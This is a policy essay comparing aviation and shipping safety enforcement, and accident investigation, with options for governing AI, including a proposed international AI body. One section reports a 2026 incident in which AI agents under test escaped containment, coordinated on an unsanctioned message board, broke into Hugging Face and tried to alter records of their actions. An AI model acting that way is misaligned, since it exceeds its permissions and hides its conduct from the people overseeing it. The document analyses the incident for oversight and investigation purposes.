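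The Council first decided a dispute on its merits in 2025, 78 years after ICAO began work. The dispute concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case against Russia in March 2022. On 12 May 2025, ICAO announced that the Council had found Russia in breach of Article 3 *bis*, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The written decision of 30 June ordered the three countries to begin negotiating "full reparation" at once, according to *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the OSCE, 2025).

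Russia appealed to the Court in September 2025. Article 86 suspends the Council's decisions during an appeal, except those about airlines, so the order to negotiate is presumably suspended. Russia's main argument is that Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in war and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction. Pezzano (2026) counters in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that a state shouldn't be able to escape its duties through a war it started illegally. He concedes that this principle would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative ruling identifies Russia as the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia also disputes the evidence and the standard of proof, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

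In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a Russian spokeswoman says that Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, and complains that the Council's members represent governments and aren't independent judges. She speaks for the losing side, but her description of the Council is accurate. The diplomats on the Council adopt technical standards, such as those for runway lights, and they also decided who was responsible for the missile that hit MH17.

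If Russia loses the appeal and still refuses to negotiate, it will lose its vote in the Assembly. It already has no seat on the Council. UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council* (2026), citing Ukraine's foreign minister, reports that Russia failed to win one in 2022 and 2025 and didn't stand this November. Iran is appealing against another Council decision, in a case that Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought over an airliner Iran shot down in 2020.

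### How countries refuse foreign airlines

Under Article 33 of the Convention, states need not recognise another country's airworthiness certificates or crew licences if the requirements behind them fall below ICAO's minimum standards. Agreements between pairs of countries usually also let either side suspend the other's airlines for safety reasons.

The United States has used this power systematically since 1992. The FAA assesses the aviation authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It rates authorities that meet ICAO standards Category 1 and the rest Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but can't add new ones. They also can't carry passengers under an American airline's flight numbers, an arrangement called codesharing.

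The European Union can ban airlines from its airspace. In January 2004 a charter jet operated by Egypt's Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline, but the passengers could not easily have known. A 2005 EU law created a common public list of banned airlines. The European Commission, advised by experts from the member states, can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. In June 2025 the list contained 169 airlines, 142 of them banned because of weak oversight in 17 countries.

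### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO's auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its aviation authority had certified airlines without checking them properly. ICAO shared its concern with other governments before publishing it that June. By then, Japan and South Korea had been refusing new flights by Thai airlines since March.

The FAA made its own assessment and downgraded Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December 2015. Thailand's aviation authority had too few technical officers and certification problems with the transport of hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). European officials also examined Thai airlines that month but decided against a ban.

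The American downgrade had little effect on Thai airlines at first, because Thai Airways had ended its last American route, a loss-making service to Los Angeles, in October. The Asian restrictions did more damage. Airlines had to cancel charter flights to Japan that they had already sold, and NokScoot, a new budget carrier, had to delay its planned Tokyo flights until 2018. A European ban would have been worse, because Thai Airways depended heavily on its routes to cities such as London and Frankfurt.

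In October 2015, Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). CAAT hired inspectors, brought in British advisers and began recertifying every Thai airline that flew abroad. In September 2017 it stopped about a dozen airlines from flying internationally because they hadn't yet been recertified. ICAO lifted its safety concern the following month.

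Thailand took almost eight more years to recover its American rating. The FAA began a full reassessment in November 2024 and listed 36 faults, according to CAAT, the Thai regulator. (The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) dates these faults to 2015, but CAAT is more likely to know.) CAAT revised its regulations, the FAA made its final check in March 2025, and Thailand regained Category 1 on 22 April.

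No airline was flying between the two countries at the time, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*. United Airlines began a service from Los Angeles to Bangkok that October, which CAAT (2025) presented as a sign of renewed confidence. The new service is weak evidence of that, since Category 2 had never stopped American airlines from flying to Thailand. The upgrade probably mattered more in Asia. The Pattaya News reports that it also made more flights possible to countries such as South Korea.

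Thailand had strong reasons to cooperate, because tourism is a large part of its economy and its airlines needed routes to rich countries. A poor country whose airlines rarely fly to Europe loses much less from a ban, and may never find the money for inspectors. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has been on the EU list since the first edition in 2006.

### Port inspections

A shipowner who wants to trade with Europe has to bring the ship into a European port, where officials can inspect and detain it. Port states share this work through regional agreements. The oldest is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) of 1982, which now has 27 active members in Europe and Canada, with Russia suspended since 2022. The Tokyo agreement covers the Asia-Pacific region and has 22 members, including China, Japan and Russia. Both are arrangements between maritime authorities rather than treaties.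 They create no new rules for ships, and inspectors apply existing IMO conventions.

A country can't protect its ships from inspection by staying out of those conventions. The 1978 protocol to SOLAS requires its parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than other ships. So a ship from a country that never ratified SOLAS must still have enough lifeboats when it enters Rotterdam.

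Inspectors can't board every ship, so they choose by risk. A ship's risk profile depends on its type and age, its record of faults and detentions, and the performance of its flag state, operating company and the classification society that surveyed it. In the region covered by the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a high-risk ship faces an inspection about every six months and a low-risk ship every two or three years. Fewer inspections save the owner time and money, so shipowners have a commercial reason to choose flag states and classification societies with good records.

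| 2025 | Paris region | Tokyo region |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detentions as a share of inspections | 4.18% | 3.53% |
| The same share in 2019 | 2.99% | 3.13% |

The figures come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. A detained ship can't sail until its owner has dealt with the dangerous faults or has permission to take it to a repair yard. Paris members banned 19 ships from their ports in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. Most bans follow repeated detentions, and some follow an owner's failure to take the ship to a repair yard as promised. A first ban lasts at least three months.

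The Paris MoU grades flag states on a white, grey or black list according to their ships' detentions over three years. It treats 7 per cent of inspections as the acceptable rate and allows a margin for chance. To reach the white list, a flag with *N* inspections must keep its detentions below roughly:

0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)

Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, which sets its white-list limit at 369 detentions. They had 338, so Panama is on the white list. Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, almost three times the number that puts a flag with that many inspections on the black list.

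The 7 per cent rate is generous. The average in 2025 was 4.18 per cent, and even Panama's ships, which did worse than average, had a rate of 5.4 per cent. The Paris MoU will introduce a new method in July 2027. To qualify for the new method's low-risk category, a ship's flag state must also show that it has undergone an IMO audit. This gives governments a reason to accept an audit, but the requirement is met regardless of what the auditors find.

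### Did inspections improve flags of convenience?

A flag of convenience is the flag of a country that registers ships for foreign owners, who usually choose it for low taxes, cheaper crews or light regulation. Panama began attracting American owners in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948. Because registries compete for fees, a strict one risks losing business to a lax one.

The largest of these registries now do reasonably well in port inspections. Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Malta are all on the Paris white list. Malta, whose flag the Erika flew when it broke up off Brittany, was on the black list in the early 2000s. Several small open registries still do very badly. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained the ship in 23 per cent of inspections of Comoros-flagged vessels and 29 per cent for Tanzania, compared with 4 per cent for Liberia.

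Port inspections probably account for some of the improvement, because a registry with thousands of ships could lose a lot of business if owners find that its flag attracts inspectors. Malta had another reason to reform, since it was about to join the EU. A registry can also lower its detention rate by expelling its worst ships, but those ships then move to a flag that will take them and are no safer than before.

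Individual ships provide better evidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001 to estimate that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63 per cent. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time. Still, owners have to repair the faults that inspectors record, so inspections very likely have some effect.

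Detention rates in both regions are higher than before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU found no particular kind of fault that explains the rise. Rates could rise without any ship getting worse if authorities got better at choosing risky ships to inspect, but the secretariat treats the figures as a possible sign of falling standards.

### Tankers under false flags

Port inspection works only on ships whose operators want to use ports where officials enforce the rules. Since Western countries restricted Russian oil exports in 2022, a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of mostly old tankers, with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, has carried the oil to buyers elsewhere. The EU had barred nearly 600 of these ships from its ports by the end of 2025, but many had no need to call there because they load in Russia, pass through European waters and unload in countries such as India and China.

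Some ships fly false flags, claiming registration in a country that never registered them or has removed them from its register. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Finland, counted 113 tankers that had carried Russian oil under a false flag in the first nine months of 2025. This is partly a side effect of enforcement, because after Panama and other countries expelled sanctioned tankers from their registers, some owners bought forged papers instead of giving up the trade. No government is responsible for a falsely flagged ship's certificates, and probably no insurer will pay for a spill.

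The tanker Kiwala shows how hard it is to stop such a ship. Estonia detained it in April 2025 because it had no valid flag, found 40 faults, and let it leave about two weeks later, once the faults had been dealt with. By September the ship was called Boracay and claimed the flag of Benin. French forces boarded it that month off the Atlantic coast, but it sailed again within days.

Under the law of the sea, a warship's crew may board a vessel on the high seas if they suspect it has no nationality. Lawyers disagree about how much further the crew may go without another legal ground. Boarding ships at sea also costs far more than sending an inspector to a dock. In January 2026, France boarded another tanker, the Grinch, in the Mediterranean, and released it the next month after the owner paid a fine.

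The Tokyo MOU's members agreed in October 2025 to consider measures against ships with fraudulent flags or certificates. The members include Russia, where much of the oil such ships carry is loaded, and China, which buys a lot of it. Better forgery detection will help little if the port's government wants the cargo.

### Who judges the judges?

Critics object that this system lets powerful states apply their own criteria to weaker ones. The EU's June 2025 list banned all airlines certified in 17 countries because of inadequate safety oversight, and 12 of those countries were African. The FAA kept Thailand in Category 2 for more than seven years after ICAO lifted its safety concern about the country. No country downgraded the United States after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, although investigators found serious failures in the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

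Defenders reply that the FAA and the EU apply ICAO's standards, which the countries they judge helped to adopt or at least accepted. An airline facing an EU ban can put its case to the Commission first. Thailand's long wait partly reflects a difference in scope, since ICAO's concern covered only the most urgent problem, while the FAA examined the whole authority. Smaller countries can also refuse aircraft. China and Ethiopia grounded the MAX first, and most of the world followed before the FAA did.

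The defence is convincing about the standards but less so about who applies them. A Thai official can check the FAA's findings against an ICAO Annex, but downgrading the FAA in return would have no effect. The Paris lists are less one-sided because the same published formula applies to every flag, though inspectors still use their judgement when they detain a ship. Political disputes also affect the system, as when Russia was suspended from the Paris MoU.

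Most of these rules would have little force against a reluctant government if other countries could not deny market access as a penalty. Thailand's airlines needed other countries' permission to fly there, and ICAO alone could not have withheld it.

### Gates for AI

A few governments and companies also control things that AI developers need.

| Gate | Who controls it | What they can refuse | Main ways round it |
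|---|---|---|---|
| EU market | European Commission | Permission to offer a model in 27 countries | Selling elsewhere, or publishing the model for download |
| Cloud services | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, under US law | Computing power to train or run a model | Other cloud companies, or a private data centre |
| Advanced chips | US government, with help from countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | The hardware itself | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, or Chinese chips |

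For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to a port is the EU market. The AI Act's reach over foreign developers resembles shipping's rule of no more favourable treatment, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. But exclusion is a weaker threat to a developer than to an airline that needs to fly to Paris, because the developer can stay out of Europe and still earn most of its revenue. In 2024 Meta released some of its Llama models that handle images in other countries, under a licence that excluded developers in the EU. The threat is more serious for a company that already has large European customers.

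American cloud companies could refuse to train a model for a developer that had failed a safety inspection, though no law currently requires them to. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, but the department didn't finish the rule under the Biden administration.

For frontier AI, the strongest way to enforce standards is to control access to chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest features. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

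American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, and of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider such sales case by case. The chips must go through independent testing in the United States, and China may receive no more than half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H200, partly to help Chinese chipmakers.

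These controls are a poor model for enforcing safety standards, because they sort buyers mainly by country. A developer in Shenzhen can't earn the right to buy Blackwell chips by passing a safety test, so the controls give it no reason to take one. The FAA, by contrast, gave Thailand a list of 36 faults and restored its rating once Thailand fixed them. The January rule does attach conditions to each sale, and American officials could in principle add a condition on how the buyer tests its models. China would very likely see such a condition as another attempt to hold back its industry, and the 25 per cent charge would make the safety purpose harder to believe. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, since it refines most of the world's supply.

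In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, much as a tanker's crew might falsely claim that their ship is registered in Benin.

Remote access is a bigger weakness because it can be legal. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can often rent the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia and send its data there. American export law was written for goods that cross a border, and the rented chip stays where it is. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to let the government control remote access too. Enforcing such a law would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers really are, and a customer can hide its identity behind a shell company, as the owners of the tankers do.

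Every gate weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy the file and no government can recall the copies. The Commission could still fine the developer and forbid European companies to offer the model, which would probably keep it out of banks and hospitals. Cloud companies and chip suppliers would also keep some influence over big operations, because serving a very large model to many users takes a lot of computing power. They would have almost no influence over a small group running one copy on rented machines, and one copy may be enough for some of the worst uses, such as help with a weapon. Regulators would therefore have to use the gates before a developer publishes the weights, and preferably before it trains the model.

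## How accident investigation changes the rules

Many new rules come from accidents, and aviation has the most developed system for changing standards after a crash. Its investigators try to find out what happened and leave punishment to others.

### Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which ICAO first adopted in 1951, makes the state where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. According to ICAO, that state can delegate the work to another state or a regional body. Ukraine delegated the investigation of the Flight MH17 crash to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. If an accident happens outside any state's territory, the state where the aircraft is registered investigates.

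The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, can each appoint an accredited representative to the investigation, who may bring advisers. The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore usually takes part when a Boeing crashes abroad, often with Boeing engineers as advisers. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the site and see the factual evidence.

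Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. For example, the Dutch Safety Board published its report on MH17 in 2015, and a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence in 2022 after a separate criminal investigation.

Pilots and mechanics who fear prosecution will tell investigators less. Annex 13 therefore protects cockpit recordings and witness statements from uses other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to the current investigation and future ones.

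Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and should publish the final one within 12 months if they can. Otherwise they must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. They can issue a safety recommendation at any stage, and a government that receives one has 90 days to say what action it will take, or why it will take none. If the fault lies in an ICAO Standard, investigators address the recommendation to ICAO, where any change goes through the usual drafting and Council vote.

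### MH370 and aircraft tracking

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Malaysia investigated as the state of registry. Its preliminary report, released on 1 May, made a single recommendation, that ICAO examine the case for a standard on real-time tracking of airliners.

ICAO held a special meeting on tracking that month, and a conference of its members backed a standard in February 2015. The Council adopted it in November 2015, and it applied from 8 November 2018. It requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes where air traffic controllers don't already do so. An airliner can fly about 225 kilometres in that time, which still leaves a large area to search. In March 2016 the Council therefore adopted a second standard, which requires new large aircraft in distress to transmit their position every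 minute without any action by the crew. After a postponement by ICAO, it took effect in 2025.

Malaysian investigators said in their final report, published in July 2018, that they could not determine why Flight MH370 was lost. The ICAO Council had been able to adopt new rules without knowing the cause, because the rules dealt with the failure to find the aircraft. The Council had also heard the idea before. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators recommended that same year that regulators study compulsory position reports. Searchers took almost two years to find the Air France wreck. The recommendation was sound, but ICAO adopted a tracking standard only after the search for MH370, which was far more public.

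Adopting a standard didn't ensure that airlines followed it. In its audits up to 2024, ICAO found that a third of states had not made sure their airlines had proper systems for controlling flights, including tracking.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut.

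Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, also examined the company and found "the disease of sloppiness" at every level. Managers had dismissed captains' requests for indicator lights. In 1983 a sister ship had sailed from Dover with its doors open because its assistant bosun had also fallen asleep.

In April 1988, IMO adopted a rule requiring indicator lights, and it took effect in October 1989. The rules on management took much longer. IMO issued guidelines in 1989 and adopted the International Safety Management Code in 1993. SOLAS made the code compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and some other vessels in July 1998, and for most other cargo ships in 2002. The code requires each company to have a safety management system, a person ashore with direct access to top management, and a procedure for reporting and analysing accidents and hazardous occurrences.

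Sheen's inquiry assigned blame and suspended the certificates of the captain and chief officer. It still led to good rules, so separating investigation from blame can't be essential to learning from an accident. Even so, in 1989 Britain set up a separate marine investigation branch whose purpose is to prevent accidents.

IMO's Casualty Investigation Code, compulsory since 2010, follows the same principle. A ship's flag state must ensure an investigation whenever the ship is lost, someone dies or the environment is severely damaged. Other states with a substantial interest can take part, and they can agree that one of them should lead. A flag state may have to investigate its own poor oversight, or mistakes by a classification society it appointed.

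### Food alerts

Food authorities need to find and remove a dangerous product before they work out everything that went wrong. EU members must immediately notify a shared alert system when they recall a food or stop it at the border because of a serious risk. FAO and WHO run a worldwide network of national contact points that cooperate voluntarily. In 2022 British scientists linked a salmonella outbreak to chocolate from a Belgian factory, which had shipped its products to at least 113 countries. The network warned those countries that April.

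### Missing investigators and missing reports

Accident investigation is the weakest area in ICAO's audits. According to ICAO, only 44 per cent of states have an independent authority for investigating accidents, and 41 per cent have measures to keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones. More than half lack the laws or agreements needed to protect records such as cockpit recordings, and fewer than a quarter train their investigators properly.

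Less than 49 per cent of states have effective procedures for publishing final accident reports within 12 months. A state without such procedures may still publish on time, but IATA, the airlines' association, found published final reports for only a little over half of the accidents between 2018 and 2023. Some authorities lack money, some have no law that lets them publish, and others decide not to release the report. An airline elsewhere with the same fault in its fleet may then never hear of it.

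The risk of prosecution can also make witnesses cautious. A Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000 after running over a metal strip that had fallen from a Continental Airlines jet. In 2010 a French court convicted Continental and one of its mechanics of involuntary manslaughter, and an appeal court overturned the convictions two years later. A mechanic who followed that case might ask for a lawyer before telling investigators how he had fitted a part. Relatives of the dead can still reasonably say that a safety report doesn't replace a trial.

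### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The two companies began a joint investigation. On 30 July a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the White House for an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*.

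OpenAI had meanwhile invited three outside researchers, two from the AI-testing nonprofit METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report the same week (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

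The day before the first visit, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR said these investigators would need.

| Access METR wanted | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models. OpenAI had deactivated the other, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents |
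| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers say that any other removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. They took no payment, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

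Unlike NTSB investigators, who don't need Boeing's goodwill to get into the next investigation, METR needs OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for admitting this, but it is also a good argument for giving investigators legal powers.

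Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports on an article by Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, who write that no government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the incident. They want Congress to create a body like the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, with clear triggers for opening a case and protection for confidential information.

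A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general have since opened inquiries, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Some can compel evidence, but their job is to enforce the law or prepare new legislation. None had an accident investigator's power to arrive in July, require OpenAI to keep the main model in working order, run the model, and publish the technical findings without OpenAI's consent.

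Nguyen and colleagues also warn that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from management's decisions. The Herald case supports them. An inquiry that stopped at the sleeping assistant bosun might have led to a rule about waking the crew, but Sheen went on to examine the managers, and IMO eventually wrote a code for companies. The outside researchers' scope covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies.

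### What the law makes developers report

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
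| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |

These laws don't clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of California's categories. The deception category covers a model that tricks its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents were taking a hacking test, and some looked for ways to alter records of what they had done, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this category applies. In Europe, OpenAI could say that most of the agents ran on an internal research model it had never put on the market.

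Other developers may learn little even from a report that the law clearly requires. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. In aviation, when the state publishes an investigator's report, every company that might have the same problem can read it.

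### Can AI firms report without blame?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others, removed the names and shared the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

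Regroup Playbook argues that protecting disclosures as aviation does would encourage AI laboratories to be open, with penalties kept for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation also calls aviation's learning culture "particularly relevant to AI" in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. But Regroup Playbook goes too far in saying that airlines and manufacturers can report without fear that the disclosure will reach a court. Boeing paid heavily for the 737 MAX. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but victims' relatives can still sue over the same facts.

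This distinction would help in Washington's debate over liability and openness. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that, at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley wanted developers to pay for the harm their agents cause, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents. Congress could do both by keeping safety reports out of court and letting victims prove their case with other evidence.

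However, Hawley also plans to let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A near-miss report would be strong evidence that a company knew. Unless such reports were protected, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to write down as little as possible.

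Competition also discourages AI companies from sharing incident reports, because a report may reveal how a company trains its models. A report about a confusing runway sign reveals nothing about an airline's business. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for several redactions. Anonymity would be harder to provide too. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report from one of five or six leading AI developers would be easy to trace. A confidential office could still receive the full report and warn the other developers, but it couldn't promise anonymity. Protection would work better for individual engineers, who mainly need protection from their own employers.

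### What would count as a near miss

Annex 13 calls an event a serious incident if there was a high probability of an accident. Investigators can often judge that probability from distances and speeds, but AI has no such measure. The OECD's public monitor sorts AI events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is one entry. "Plausibly" is too broad for a legal duty to report, since agents break small rules all the time and a regulator could receive thousands of reports a day.

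A better criterion might be whether a safeguard the developer relied on had failed. An agent that got out of its test environment would count, even if someone stopped it before it reached another company's computers, but one that tried to get out and couldn't would not. Developers would also have to look for such cases. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after hearing about OpenAI's and reviewing old tests.

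OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in the July tests from one another. If it relied on similar isolation in May, this reporting criterion would have required a report two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

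## Proposals for an AI body built on these models

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed dividing the oversight of AI, much as in aviation, among a new International AI Organization (IAIO), national regulators and countries that control access to their markets. Other writers prefer a scientific panel, a shared laboratory, a common label for AI systems, or inspectors like those who check nuclear plants. In September 2026 more than twenty political leaders asked governments to consider an international body, but the American and Chinese presidents were not among them.

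### How the International AI Organization would work

The IAIO would certify countries rather than developers or models. Its staff would check whether a country had put the international standards into its law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Trager and colleagues would also have it assess results, following the example of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF judges countries on eleven outcomes as well as on their laws, and puts those with weak systems on a grey or black list. Assessing results would make it harder for a country to improve its standing mainly through paperwork, but somebody would first have to define good results for AI.

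Developers would deal with their own national regulator. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, the regulator would issue three kinds of licence.

1. A developer would need one for each frontier model, for example any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. Before building the model, it would tell the regulator about the data, training method and hardware. The developer or an outside tester would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.
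2. A company that trained models above a certain size would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
3. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. It could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, and it would have to account for its chips and report customers who trained frontier models.

The suggested threshold of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it, and regulators would certainly have to raise it now, because it would cover many models that are far from the frontier.

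Under the proposal, certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, along with goods made using those products. Trade law may not allow a ban that broad. Certified countries could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified ones. The export rules borrow from groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell.

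One practical advantage of leaving oversight of developers to national regulators is that a government with a leading AI industry would not have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, where they might learn how to build the same models. A country with few experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The disadvantage is that everyone else would depend on the national regulator, and the 737 MAX showed how much even an experienced regulator can miss.

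The IAIO would have more power than the bodies it copies. ICAO leaves other governments to decide how to respond to a poor audit, but if the IAIO withdrew a country's certificate, every member would have to act on that decision. A vote on a large country could therefore split the organisation. The nearest precedent for this power is probably IMO's judgement on whether a country trains its seafarers properly.

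Trager and colleagues don't settle who would vote. They doubt that the IAIO should be a UN agency, because the five permanent members of the Security Council are rivals in AI, whereas they shared interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. An independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups might work instead, but either would find it harder to persuade countries that it had the right to judge them.

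The scheme covers only civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft. But a government could escape the IAIO's rules by putting an AI project under its defence ministry.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

A country that refuses another's products loses trade, while every country gets the safety benefit, so each government would prefer that others do the refusing. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its national law in advance to be certified. The restrictions would then apply as soon as another country lost its certificate, and a government that wanted to avoid enforcing them would have to change its law.

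In an example with three invented countries, Aldoria has the world's leading developer, Belmar is a large customer, and Corvia has dropped its oversight to attract AI companies. If Aldoria or Belmar refuses Corvia's products, the refusing country loses 3 points because it gives up cheap services. Every refusal also shrinks Corvia's unsafe industry, which gives Aldoria and Belmar 2 points each.

| Who refuses Corvia's products | Result for Aldoria | Result for Belmar |
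|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Aldoria only | −1 | +2 |
| Belmar only | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

Aldoria is 1 point better off if it keeps buying from Corvia, whatever Belmar does. The same is true for Belmar, so both keep buying, although both would be better off if both refused.

Now suppose that both countries have already put the restrictions into law, and that a government would lose 5 points in political effort by repealing them. It would gain only 1 point from repeal and would also lose its certificate. Both countries therefore keep the restrictions and end up 1 point ahead, as the proposal intends.

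The rule works much less well if Aldoria drops its oversight. Belmar would then lose, say, 30 points by keeping its law, which would cut it off from the best models, and would still lose only 5 by repealing it. Repeal would also end Belmar's certification, but with Aldoria gone, no certified country would remain to refuse its products. Belmar would therefore repeal the law, and Aldoria could have predicted this before it left.

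More members would help. Suppose Belmar also earned 6 points from selling to each of several other certified countries. Repeal would save it 25 points, so it would keep the restrictions only if it feared losing at least five of those markets. But those five countries would want Aldoria's models too, and each would keep its own restrictions only if it expected the others to do so. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that left only a weaker agreement, or none.

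So the rule would probably stop members from ignoring a small offender but do little to restrain the country whose models they most want. Members would have more leverage over that country if they controlled something it couldn't replace, such as the Dutch machines for making advanced chips.

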